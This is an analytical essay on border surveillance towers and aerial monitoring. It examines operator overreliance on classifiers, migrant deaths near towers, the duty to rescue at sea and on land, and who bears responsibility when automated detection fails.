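Operators also need to be able to overrule the software without penalty. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. Operators usually relied on the automatic settings, so anyone who doubted them had to go against routine. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decisions rather than an operator's bias.

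Operators can also be wrong to disagree with a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Operators who are free to disagree also need superiors who listen, and survivors said the soldiers at the Gaza barrier did not have them.

An agency can check how often its operators disagree with the system by recording their decisions. An operator who judges 90% of the illustrative tower's alerts correctly will approve about a quarter of them. One who approves nearly all of them is probably approving most of the false ones.

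### Remedies and the evidence for them

Showing operators how reliable the software is takes little effort, but there is limited evidence that it helps. In the aircraft experiments, participants were told that an adviser either had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. For the matched public sample, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A reliability label may therefore help trained operators. But these labels described the adviser in general, while a tower would show a score for each alert, and scores calibrated at one site can be misleading at another.

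A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the software's answer for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A border agency could ask operators to classify a picture before seeing the software's label, although each alert would take longer.

Planted test targets have been in use for longer. Many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure screeners' performance. On a quiet day, the illustrative tower sends 41 alerts, and 2% of them show a person. If an agency added five recorded alerts showing people, that share would rise to 13%. The software would have to tell the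 operator which alerts were tests before a patrol set out. Planted alerts test only the operator, so the agency would still need staged crossings to test the tower. It is somewhat uncertain how well planted tests would work with automatic alerts, since *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that few studies have examined such alerts as an aid to airport screeners.

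Independent second checks are routine in English breast screening, where two readers examine every scan. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not test how much the second reader adds. If two surveillance operators each dismiss 10% of real alerts, and their errors are unrelated, they will both dismiss the same alert only 1% of the time. The gain would be smaller if, as would often happen, both struggled with the same blurred picture. To save time, the second operator could check only the alerts that the first had dismissed, without knowing about the first decision. The second operator would still have to check three quarters of the illustrative tower's alerts.

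An agency could also limit the number of towers per operator, but limiting alerts would be more sensible because some towers are much busier than others. If operators should spend no more than half their time on alerts, and an alert takes a minute on average, the limit is 30 an hour. That allows 14 of the illustrative towers on an ordinary day, but only five when 100 people pass each one. The evidence does not support any particular figure. It is also unclear whether fixed time limits help. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners restricted to 20 minutes detected no more planted threats than those who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes measuring each operator's workload and assigning reviews accordingly.

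Random review of footage that raised no alert is the only one of these remedies that can find people the software missed. The illustrative tower misses one person every two days. If each missed person stays in view for 30 minutes, about 1% of the tower's footage shows someone it missed. An agency with 20 such towers could review 300 random ten-second clips a day in 50 minutes, and about three of them would show a missed person. Reviewers might overlook one of the three, because such clips are rare. They would still find about 15 such clips a week, enough to notice if the detector's miss rate doubled. The agency could also mix in clips known to show people to measure how many the reviewers overlook.

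This calculation assumes that the camera was pointing at the missed person. When radar steers the camera, a person the radar missed may never appear in the footage. The agency would therefore also have to point the cameras in random directions sometimes and check the tower's alerts against footprints.

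## Danger to people crossing and the duty to rescue them

A person whom a tower fails to detect may get past the Border Patrol or die of heat within the tower's range. Critics make three accusations about such deaths, often in the same article, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Accusation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not notice people in distress | Logs with no alert while the person was in view | An alert or track for that person |
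| Towers push people onto deadlier routes | Deaths that shift after towers go up, compared with similar places that got none | The same shift in both places |
| Staff learn of the danger and no help follows | An alert or emergency call and no search | Records of a search |

If surveillance towers divert people onto other routes, we would expect more deaths outside the towers' range. A body found near a tower is therefore poor evidence of diversion and can weaken that claim, though it may support the accusation that people in danger were not rescued.

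### Deaths within range of a tower

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published "Dying on Camera", the first comprehensive map of deaths near the border's surveillance towers. The journalists compared the positions of nearly 600 towers with nearly 4,000 places where human remains had been found. A summary of the main article, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), reports that more than 1,050 people, roughly a quarter of the cases, died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died near autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021.

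Texas was the largest gap in earlier records of migrant deaths because each county handles its own death investigations. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that journalists asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for their files and received usable ones from 14, which supplied more than 1,500 cases. About 1,700 more came from Humane Borders, which maps deaths in Arizona, and nearly 1,000 from the aid group No More Deaths. The journalists left out deaths whose location was too vague to map.

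The journalists counted a death only if the tower was already standing when the person died. They used satellite images from several sources to date each tower's construction to the period between the last image without it and the first image with it. To date the deaths, they consulted Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, on how to estimate the time of death from a description of a body and its surroundings. For example, if a tower first appears in a June image and someone finds a skeleton beside it in July, the person probably died before the tower went up, so the death is not counted. If someone finds a body there in September that has been dead for a week, the death is counted.

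The team also estimated whether the ground blocked the tower's view. A test of this kind draws a straight line from the camera to the spot where the person died. If a is the camera's height above sea level, b the height of the spot and d the distance between them, the line's height at a distance x from the camera is

a + (b − a) × x / d

A camera cannot see a spot if the ground rises above the straight line between the two. With a camera at 510 metres and a body at 470 metres, the line is at 490 metres halfway along, so a 495-metre ridge there blocks the view and a 485-metre ridge does not. Most of the deaths were outside such blind spots, but terrain maps usually leave out bushes, which can also hide a person. The example camera discussed earlier could recognise a standing person a mile away, but someone lying flat only at less than half that distance.

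The figure of 1,050 is probably too low as a count of deaths near towers. The journalists had positions for about 600 of the roughly 800 towers, and No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database* warns that its records leave out thousands of people whose bodies nobody has found. The figure probably overstates missed detections, because some towers were out of order and others may have detected the person.

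### Two deaths and what the towers may have recorded

José Morales Bernal, aged 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024. He was within range of three newly installed Anduril towers, and O'Donnell and Guo write that his crossing should have set off "a chain of technological alerts and human responses". Landfill employees spotted him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the closest tower.

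That distance makes the case unusually strong. If the tower's range was 1.5 miles, he had to walk at least 1.4 miles within range to reach the place where he died, which takes more than 40 minutes at two miles an hour. Lying still may explain why a radar would lose him at the end, but not why it would fail to detect him on the way there. Either the equipment missed him during that walk, or it produced an alert and nobody reached him in time.

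The evidence is weaker in the Otay Mountain Wilderness near San Diego, where hills block many views. Times of San Diego counted at least 138 sets of remains within range of a tower over four years. MIT Technology Review estimated that more than half lay where a camera had a clear view, according to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). One of the dead was Graciela Gómez Hernández, aged 30. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) is about her last messages to her family. She crossed on 14 September 2025 and wrote that afternoon that she could not go on. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, and an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away but behind a hill. The Border Patrol did not tell the journalists whether the General Dynamics tower was working.

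*She Died at the San Diego Border* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Perlmutter, who sees "two distinct possibilities" in such deaths: the system failed to detect people in distress, or it detected them and officials did not respond. Other possibilities are that a tower detected someone who was still walking well and an operator put more urgent alerts first, or that a patrol went out and failed to find the person. An agency would need a different remedy for each, such as a better detector, more staff or a drone.

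Current and former agents and officials supported several of these explanations. They told the journalists that software had classified groups of people as cattle, that towers had failed to capture crossings and that too few agents were available to answer alerts. If an agency has set its towers to send alerts only for people and vehicles, a tower that labels a group of people as cattle sends no alert, just as if it had missed them, even if it tracks them the whole way. The agents and officials know the equipment, but their accounts include no error rates and do not explain any particular death.

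Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. The second point is correct, but it is less reassuring because no one has checked the alerts around each death. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, described what the towers' AI does and said the agency evaluates them on detection, coordination of the response, agent safety and mission outcomes. Neither reply substantively addressed the journalists' detailed questions.

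CBP could settle some cases from its own records. EFF quotes a privacy document for an Anduril tower proposed in San Clemente, California, that describes a system storing each event under its own identifier so that staff can replay it. However, *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that CBP has no process for investigating a death as a possible surveillance failure, and that it typically deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Searchers collected Gómez Hernández's remains about two weeks after her last message, so on that schedule the footage would still have existed. When a body lies undiscovered for months, it is stronger evidence that nobody noticed the person, but CBP will usually have deleted the footage by then.

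Reviewing the deaths would not be a large task. The investigation's 1,050 cases over about 11 years amount to fewer than two a week along the whole border. For each death, reviewers could look up the alerts from every tower in range, save the footage and establish when the person was last in view.

Even complete reviews would not show whether towers make crossing safer overall, because agencies build towers where many people cross. Suppose 100,000 people pass within range of towers and 100 die, while 10,000 cross elsewhere and 50 die. Two thirds of the deaths are near towers, but the death rate there is one in 1,000, compared with one in 200 elsewhere. The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants* points out that no one knows what share of journeys end in death, because people cross in secret. The investigation is good evidence that being within range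 of a tower does not reliably lead to rescue, but it cannot show how many people crossed the same ground safely or how many the towers helped to save.

### Whether towers push people onto deadlier routes

Official counts of deaths among people crossing the border averaged 359 a year from fiscal year 1998 to 2021, about 8,600 in all. Researchers put the toll over roughly the same period at 10,000 or more, according to The Intercept (2023). Most of the dead succumbed to heat or thirst far from a road, and critics say surveillance is one reason they were in such remote places. According to Politico Magazine's *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), supporters of a "smart wall" call it a humane alternative to a physical one, while people who have studied the systems believe the technology helped drive deaths to record levels.

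The best-known test is *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2019), by Samuel Chambers, Geoffrey Boyce and colleagues. They studied a busy crossing corridor in southern Arizona where CBP had built SBInet's towers. They mapped the ground visible from the towers and modelled how much energy a person would use to walk across the landscape, given its slope and surface. They then compared both maps with where people had died before and after the towers went up. Remains turned up increasingly outside the towers' view, on ground that took more effort to cross.

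An equation that Kent Pandolf and colleagues developed for the US Army in 1977 shows why harder ground can kill. It estimates the power in watts that a walker uses:

power = 1.5W + 2(W + L)(L/W)² + η(W + L)(1.5V² + 0.35VG)

W is body weight and L is the load, both in kilograms. V is speed in metres a second, G is the slope in per cent, and η is a factor for the surface, about 1.1 for a dirt road and 1.5 for heavy brush. A 70-kilogram person carrying 10 kilograms along a flat dirt road at 1.2 metres a second uses about 300 watts. The same person climbing a 10% slope through heavy brush at half that speed uses about 425 watts. Each kilometre also takes twice as long, so it requires almost three times as much energy. Most of the extra energy becomes heat. When the air is hotter than skin, the body can shed that heat only by sweating, which takes about 0.8 litres of extra water over 5 kilometres.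 Walking that distance also means more than an extra hour in the sun.

Chambers and colleagues found a correlation, but the Border Patrol also added agents, fences and road checkpoints in southern Arizona over the same years. Smugglers had their own reasons for choosing a route, and the records depend on where people search for bodies. If towers helped agents rescue people who collapsed in view, a larger share of remains would be found out of view even if nobody changed route. Researchers cannot separate that effect from diversion with a map of deaths alone. They would also need to know where people walked and where agents rescued them.

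Later studies support parts of the argument. In *Science* in 2021, Shane Campbell-Staton and colleagues modelled water loss on a route from Nogales into Arizona and found that deaths clustered where they predicted severe dehydration. This supports the link between terrain and death but does not test the effect of towers. Treyger and colleagues found that arrests fell where CBP installed fixed towers, which could mean that people walked around them, but also that people gave up trying to cross. No independent team appears to have repeated the Arizona analysis in another corridor, and Coda Story notes that there is little research on border surveillance and migrant deaths.

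Other kinds of enforcement can make it harder to tell how surveillance towers affect deaths, as events around El Paso show. The Border Patrol's El Paso sector, which includes all of New Mexico's border, used to have among the fewest deaths on the southern border. That changed after the city joined Operation Lone Star, the Texas governor's border campaign, in December 2022, according to The Texas Tribune's *After El Paso joined Abbott's border crackdown, the number of dead migrants* (2025). Authorities recorded 299 sets of remains in the sector from January 2023 to August 2024, the period in which Morales Bernal died. A study that looked only at new towers could attribute to them deaths that resulted from the state's campaign.

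Not all the deaths happen in remote places. In No More Deaths' *A New Report Shows Skyrocketing Deaths in El Paso*, a researcher describes finding remains in Sunland Park, New Mexico, across the street from a cemetery and about 50 feet from a main road. Diversion into distant desert cannot explain that death, although a long detour might have exhausted the person before they reached the town.

Border authorities blame smugglers for the deaths of people crossing and say they need surveillance to find and save people, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. Smugglers and surveillance can both contribute to the same death, for example when a smuggler abandons someone on a route chosen to avoid a surveillance tower.

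### What the rescue figures count

CBP reported nearly 13,000 Border Patrol rescues and 557 deaths in fiscal year 2021, and about 22,000 rescues the following year. Broadly, the agency counts a rescue when its agents help someone who might otherwise have died or suffered serious injury, such as a person pulled from a river, found in a sealed lorry or reached after an emergency call. The totals do not show how many rescues began with a tower's alert, so comparing them with the 1,050 deaths does not measure what towers achieve.

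The increase is also hard to interpret. Rescues rose by about 70% in a year when Border Patrol encounters on the southwest border rose by about a third. Crossings may have become more dangerous, or agents may have searched harder or recorded more of what they did.

Agents judge for themselves whether someone needed rescuing, and a rescue is often also an arrest. *911 on the border* (2024), by Type Investigations with High Country News, cites internal documents and data logs indicating that the agency picks up thousands of callers alive. But these records also show that pursuit can create danger. People running from agents have drowned or fallen from cliffs. If agents chase a group at night and later find someone from it with a broken leg, this counts as another rescue, even though the person might not have been hurt without the chase.

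CBP has published cases in which surveillance brought help quickly. In one, reported by El American, a mobile surveillance operator saw two people beside the barrier near Sunland Park before dawn. Medics arrived within minutes and found an unconscious man, who later died in hospital. In another, carried by the Star-Telegram, a National Guardsman using an infrared camera saw a man fall from the wall and lie motionless. In both cases a person was watching the images. Someone who saw the fall would understand at once why the man had stopped moving, while software that follows only moving objects might stop tracking him.

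Emergency calls provide the clearest evidence that help does not always follow a report of danger. In *Left to Die* (2021), No More Deaths and Coalición de Derechos Humanos examined cases that their volunteers had passed to the Border Patrol. They could not confirm any search or rescue effort in 63% of them. The cases do not represent all calls, because they include only people who had turned to volunteers, and the Border Patrol may have made some searches that it did not report back. But the agency had been told that someone was in danger, so a better detector would have made no difference in these cases.

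### Boats seen from the air

Frontex began chartering surveillance planes in 2017 and has flown a Heron drone from Malta since 2021. The aircraft send live video to the agency's headquarters in Warsaw. They cannot take people off a sinking boat, so their value for rescue depends on whom Frontex alerts and how those people respond.

The fishing boat *Adriana* left Libya in June 2023 with up to 750 people aboard. A Frontex plane found it south-west of Greece at 09:47 UTC on 13 June, and Frontex informed the Greek and Italian authorities. The plane soon had to leave because it was low on fuel. The boat sank off Pylos about 13 hours after the sighting, and 104 people survived.

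In a statement two days later, Frontex said it had offered Greece more help from the air. Greek authorities asked it to send its drone to another emergency instead, south of Crete, where about 80 people were in danger. By the time the drone reached the *Adriana*'s last known position, the boat had gone. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, later found that Frontex had offered aerial assistance four times and that Greece had not answered.

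Greek officials said the people aboard had refused help because they wanted to reach Italy. Survivors said the coastguard capsized the boat by towing it, which the coastguard denied. Frontex's own fundamental rights office concluded that Greece appeared to have declared a rescue operation too late and sent too few suitable vessels. O'Reilly also examined Frontex's decision not to broadcast a mayday relay, a radio call that alerts every ship nearby. Frontex said it had told the responsible rescue centres and had not judged the danger to be immediate. In her inquiry, published in February 2024, O'Reilly called for clearer rules on when the agency should send a mayday relay.

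Four months earlier, how people interpreted a detection had been decisive in a shipwreck off Cutro in southern Italy. On the evening of 25 February 2023, a Frontex plane filmed a boat with one person visible on deck. Its thermal camera picked up heat that suggested many more people below. Frontex passed this to Italy and later said that the boat had shown no signs of distress. Despite the evidence of crowding, the authorities treated the boat as a matter for law enforcement until it was too late. Italian police vessels went out to intercept it but turned back in rough seas. The boat broke up near the shore before dawn, and at least 94 people died.

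Further south, critics object to the response that follows a detection. In *Airborne Complicity* (2022), Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics compared Frontex flights with interceptions by Libyan forces. They found that the Libyans tended to intercept more boats on days with more flying hours, but found no meaningful effect on the death rate. The correlation alone does not prove that the flights caused the interceptions, because boats, planes and coastguards all go out more in calm weather. Frontex answers that its surveillance saves lives, that it must alert the responsible rescue centres and that those centres, including Libya's, direct the rescue. Libyan forces take the people they pick up back to Libya, where UN investigators found in 2023 reasonable grounds to believe that migrants had suffered crimes against humanity.

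### The legal duty at sea and on land

International law sets out a duty to rescue people at sea in some detail. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the masters of their ships to help anyone in danger of being lost, as long as this does not seriously endanger the ship. The 1979 search and rescue convention requires coastal states to arrange help regardless of a person's nationality or legal status, and to see that survivors reach a place of safety. Under international aviation standards, a pilot who sees a vessel in distress should, where possible, keep it in sight and report its position to a rescue centre.

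EU rules from 2014 explain how to recognise distress during sea operations that Frontex coordinates. Officers must consider whether the boat is seaworthy, how many people it carries, what supplies and safety equipment it has, and the weather. A request for help is relevant, but a boat can be in distress without one. If people on a boat in distress refuse help, officers must keep watching the boat and take whatever measures the passengers' safety requires. The passengers' wish to reach Italy therefore could not by itself end the duty towards an overcrowded trawler.

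No comparable treaty covers the desert. Under US common law, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, except when the bystander caused the danger or has already taken charge of the person. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence, although the state owes more to people in its custody. European law is stricter. France and Germany make it a crime to withhold help that a person could safely give, and the European Court of Human Rights requires states to take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life.

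A thermal image of a person in danger can therefore have different legal consequences at sea and on land, even if the danger is equally great. Detailed rescue rules cover a person drifting in a boat without fuel, while a person lying without water in Arizona depends largely on the Border Patrol's own policies.

### When detection creates a duty to help

There is a moral argument that does not depend on where the person is. It runs as follows:

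1. The person is in serious danger and cannot escape it alone.
2. The agency knows this, or would know if it took reasonable care.
3. The agency can help at a cost that is small compared with the harm.
4. Anyone who knows of such danger, and can help at such a cost, ought to help.
5. So the agency ought to help.

The general principle in step 4 resembles one that the philosopher Peter Singer defended in 1972 with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Detection matters because it supplies the knowledge in step 2. It can also remove the excuse that someone else will act, because in remote areas the operator may be the only person who knows that anyone is there.

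The duty to rescue migrants still applies when they chose the risk or smugglers put them in danger, though some people object on these grounds. Rescue teams help reckless climbers, and a child in a pond needs pulling out even if someone else pushed them in. A more serious objection is that rescue encourages others to cross. Alejandra Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that search and rescue had increased attempts to cross the central Mediterranean between 2011 and 2020. Claudio Deiana and colleagues, however, found that smugglers responded to rescue operations by using flimsier boats, which offset some of the gain in safety. Rescue plans should account for this response, but it is a poor reason to leave someone to die, because that would use the person's death as a warning to others.

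If towers did push someone onto a deadlier route, the agency would also owe that person help because it had contributed to the danger. The evidence that towers divert people is not strong enough to show that this happened in an individual case, but the five steps do not depend on it.

Step 2 is harder to apply when software monitors the border. Suppose an alert shows someone motionless at three in the afternoon in July, and nobody opens it until the next morning because the operator has a backlog. No individual knew about the danger, but the agency had the information and could foresee that a single operator would fall behind. A hospital that installs call buttons but leaves the ward unstaffed cannot defend itself by saying that no nurse heard the bell. The agency therefore has a duty, before any alert arrives, to provide enough staff or have the software pass unopened alerts to someone else.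 This does not settle who is to blame if it fails to do so.

When a system detects a possible person with low confidence, the agency has a duty to look again. Under the dispatch rule described earlier, a warm shape that is probably not a person can still justify a patrol if someone lying there might die. But sun-warmed rocks could produce hundreds of such shapes in an afternoon, and the agency may have only three patrols. The agency would do better to send a drone to view the shape from another angle, then send a patrol if the new view makes it more likely that the shape is a person.

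The hardest case for the argument is a system set to ignore people who lie still. An agency might choose this setting to avoid false alarms from rocks and sleeping cattle, but the system would then produce no alert when someone collapsed. If only an actual detection could create a duty, the agency could escape the duty by making its software less sensitive. Step 2 prevents this because it covers what the agency "would know if it took reasonable care". People in the greatest danger often stop moving, and an agency that knows this and still uses the setting has chosen not to find out about them.

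Reasonable care has limits, because a radar cannot detect a motionless person through the Doppler effect, whatever its settings. But the software can detect that someone walked into a valley and did not come out. It could then keep the alert open and turn a thermal camera back to the person's last known position. If the illustrative tower lost half of its 50 or so daily tracks while people were still within range, it would need about 25 extra checks a day. At a minute each, the checks for 20 towers would take more than eight hours of operator time a day, roughly one extra shift. An agency that could not afford this all year could do it on days of extreme heat or cold.

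## Responsibility when a system contributes to harm

An agency can fail to rescue someone even though no employee decided to let that person die. Responsibility for the death depends on facts that are seldom public, so an invented case is the easiest place to start.

At two o'clock one July morning, five people walk close together through a valley where cattle graze. A tower's radar detects them at 1.4 miles and turns a thermal camera towards them. In the picture they merge into one wide shape, which the classifier scores 0.62 for "animal" and 0.31 for "person". The tower sends an alert only when the score for a person or vehicle reaches 0.5, so the operator, who handles alerts from 20 towers, receives nothing. At dawn a woman in the group injures her ankle, and the others go on without her. At noon a Border Patrol agent drives along a road 600 metres from her, checks a phone app for alerts,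 finds none and drives on, and she dies of heat that afternoon.

The details are realistic. The wrong label matches what agents have reported. CBP counts animal detections as false positives, and dot.LA describes Anduril's towers as "built to ignore animals".

### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

Calling someone responsible for the woman's death could mean four things. People cause a harm if it would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without something they did or failed to do. They are to blame if they also deserve criticism for it. They are liable if the law makes them pay for it. They are accountable if others are entitled to demand an explanation from them.

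In this case, each kind of responsibility could fall on a different party. A contractor who labelled the training pictures helped cause the error by drawing one box around each tight group, but was following instructions and had no reason to expect harm. An official who read that the classifier mistook groups for cattle, and approved it without any safeguard, may be to blame. If the woman's family wins a negligence claim, the government pays, because the Federal Tort Claims Act generally makes it the defendant in place of its employees. A programme manager who started work a week after the death may have to explain it to Congress despite having had no part in it.

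The explanation can be the hardest of these to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people and machines share tasks and affect one another, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to work out who was responsible.

### The choices behind the missing alert

| Choice | Who made it | Effect on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier's developers | The classifier had learned from few night pictures of people walking close together |
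| Threshold | The supplier proposed 0.5 and the agency's programme office accepted it | A score of 0.31 produced no alert |
| Siting | The local Border Patrol sector | The group crossed far from the tower, where several people blur into one shape |
| Staffing | Agency headquarters | Nobody was watching the live pictures |
| Procurement terms | The agency's contracting office and the supplier | Payment depended on how often the towers worked, whatever they missed |

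With a threshold of 0.3, the system would have sent the operator a picture. Better training data or a closer tower might have had the same result. Each original choice could have looked reasonable to the office that made it, since a higher threshold spares operators false alarms and a distant tower covers more ground.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to argue that analyzing AI risks requires looking at the whole system of people and technology. AUC measures a classifier's accuracy across all possible thresholds. A classifier with an excellent AUC could still have contributed to the woman's death, because AUC does not account for where the tower stands or whether anyone checks what the software discards.

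### The argument that nobody is to blame

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which no one is to blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the maker or operator of such a machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

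In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame its programmers, who may have warned of its limits, or its commander, who could not have predicted the attack. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Surveillance towers do not attack people, so only his point about responsibility applies to them.

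Applied to the invented case, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew about it and could control it.
2. The operator did not know about the group and could not change the classification.
3. The developer could not foresee this error.
4. So nobody is to blame.

The claim about the operator is the strongest part. CBP's programme description, reproduced by HigherGov, states that agents "do not need to watch screens" because the system will alert them. Anduril (2019), in answers published by the campaign group Privacy International, wrote that authorised users could open live video but that operators typically received a few still images with each alert. The operator could have opened this tower's video at two in the morning, but had no reason to choose it over the other 19. An operator who had taken an emergency call about the group and done nothing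 would be much harder to excuse.

People can be to blame for harm even if they did not know of the danger. It is enough that they should have known of it and could have reduced it, perhaps months earlier. For example, a driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame when they fail, even without knowing they were worn.

This weaker standard makes it harder to excuse the developer. Nobody could have predicted that the classifier would mislabel these five people on this night, but tests could show how often it mislabels groups. Suppose they show that it classes 3% of groups as animals. If an agency has 800 such towers and one group passes each tower every week, the towers will miss

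800 × 52 × 0.03 = 1,248 groups a year

If one missed group in 1,000 includes someone whom an alert would have saved, the agency should expect about 1.25 deaths a year from this error. The chance of at least one death in a year is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 71%. So the argument fails on either reading of "knew". If "knew" means knowing about the particular error, the opening premise is false, because blame doesn't require that. If it means only that someone should have known of the risk, the developer could have foreseen that risk.

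Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning in use, and Anduril has promoted its towers in similar terms. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* reports that Matt Steckman, the company's chief revenue officer, said the software would make a tower increasingly efficient at detecting people. Macey describes the towers as constantly training algorithms "at the edge", meaning on the equipment itself. If a classifier changes in use, last year's test results may not apply to the version that processed the picture of the five walkers. But people decide whether to allow those changes, and they can keep the software fixed between tests.

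The argument also covers only the operator and the developer. Other people chose to use the classifier and decided where to put the tower and whether anyone would watch its images.

### Blame for deploying the system

Choosing to deploy a system with a known error rate can itself be blameworthy, depending on whether the agency took precautions that were worth their cost. We do not normally blame road builders for building roads, even though they know that people will die on those roads.

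Suppose the 800 towers each send an operator five pictures a day of wide shapes labelled as animals, and each picture takes ten seconds to check. That would add 11 hours of work a day across the network and, at $60 an hour, cost about $243,000 a year. If the checks prevented half of the expected deaths, each life saved would cost roughly $390,000. An agency that knew the error rate and refused such a cheap precaution would have little excuse, though its refusal would be much easier to defend if the same check cost $100 million a year.

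The people who knew the relevant facts may also have worked in different offices. In the invented case, the programme office knew that the classifier mistook groups for cattle, the local sector knew that both people and cattle used the valley, and headquarters knew that nobody watched the live pictures. Only the agency as a whole had all three facts. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an organisation can be responsible as a body if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and can act on that judgement. A border agency that tests equipment, sets policy and gives orders meets those conditions, so it can be to blame for having no procedure that brought the facts together.

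Critics object that blaming an institution protects the people who run it and leaves taxpayers to pay any damages. This is a good reason to look for individual failures as well. An official who approved a classifier without a safeguard is still at fault even if the agency was too.

Perhaps nobody would be to blame if the developer and the agency had tested the tower thoroughly with groups, cattle and summer heat, and it then failed because of a rare reflection that no reasonable test would have included. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines. The agency would still owe the family an explanation, and a legislature could require it to pay compensation without proof of fault.

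### Blame falling on the nearest person

Even when several people share the blame, most of it may fall on whoever was closest to the event. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, a human absorbs the damage. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in the newspaper column *Moral crumple zones*). Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

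The column applies the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, sometimes as a vehicle and sometimes as a bicycle. US accident investigators found that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for inadequate safety management and failing to guard against drivers' overreliance on the automation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but she was the only one punished criminally for a failure to which Uber's decisions had also contributed.

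In the invented case, the operator was on duty, the tower was working and nobody responded. A superior who knew only that might conclude that the operator was inattentive. The field agent is even more exposed to blame because he or she drove within 600 metres of a dying woman. Both names are on a duty roster, whereas finding out who chose the threshold could take months. Yet the agent had no reason to stop, and it would be unfair to criticise either of them for trusting the absence of an alert if the agency had trained them to.

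Official descriptions of the human role can make this kind of blame more likely. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that DHS judged that a CBP system for telling people, animals and vehicles apart was not "rights-impacting", because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. In its 2019 answers, Anduril similarly said that alerts go to a "human decision-maker for validation". Neither description fits the woman's death, because the software's error kept the case from reaching a person.

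Elish's examples show that blame can shift in this way, but not how often it does. At the US border, it may be more common for nobody to be blamed, since CBP does not formally investigate whether its towers should have detected the people who died near them.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing, for judging whether people are really in control of an automated system. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

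The tower fails the tracking condition. A person alone in the heat is a strong reason to send help, but once the software had classified the group as animals, nothing that happened to the woman could change its response. A more attentive operator would not have fixed this. The agency could have improved tracking by having the software send a picture whenever part of a supposed herd stopped moving for several hours in extreme heat.

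The condition is harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. The tower responded well to one of the agency's aims, which was to avoid sending patrols to cattle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to moral reasons, so the agency's convenience is not enough, but they do not say how much weight rescue should have against other duties.

As for tracing, the operator knew how to handle an alert but may never have learned that the classifier confused groups with cattle, and had no authority to change the threshold in any case. The field agent knew only what the app displayed. If the official who approved the classifier understood its errors and accepted responsibility for them, the death can be traced to that official and the tracing condition is met. If the official signed a form without understanding the system, and nobody else understood it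 either, the condition fails, even if the agency has the operator click "approve" on every alert.

### What Anduril's statement leaves open

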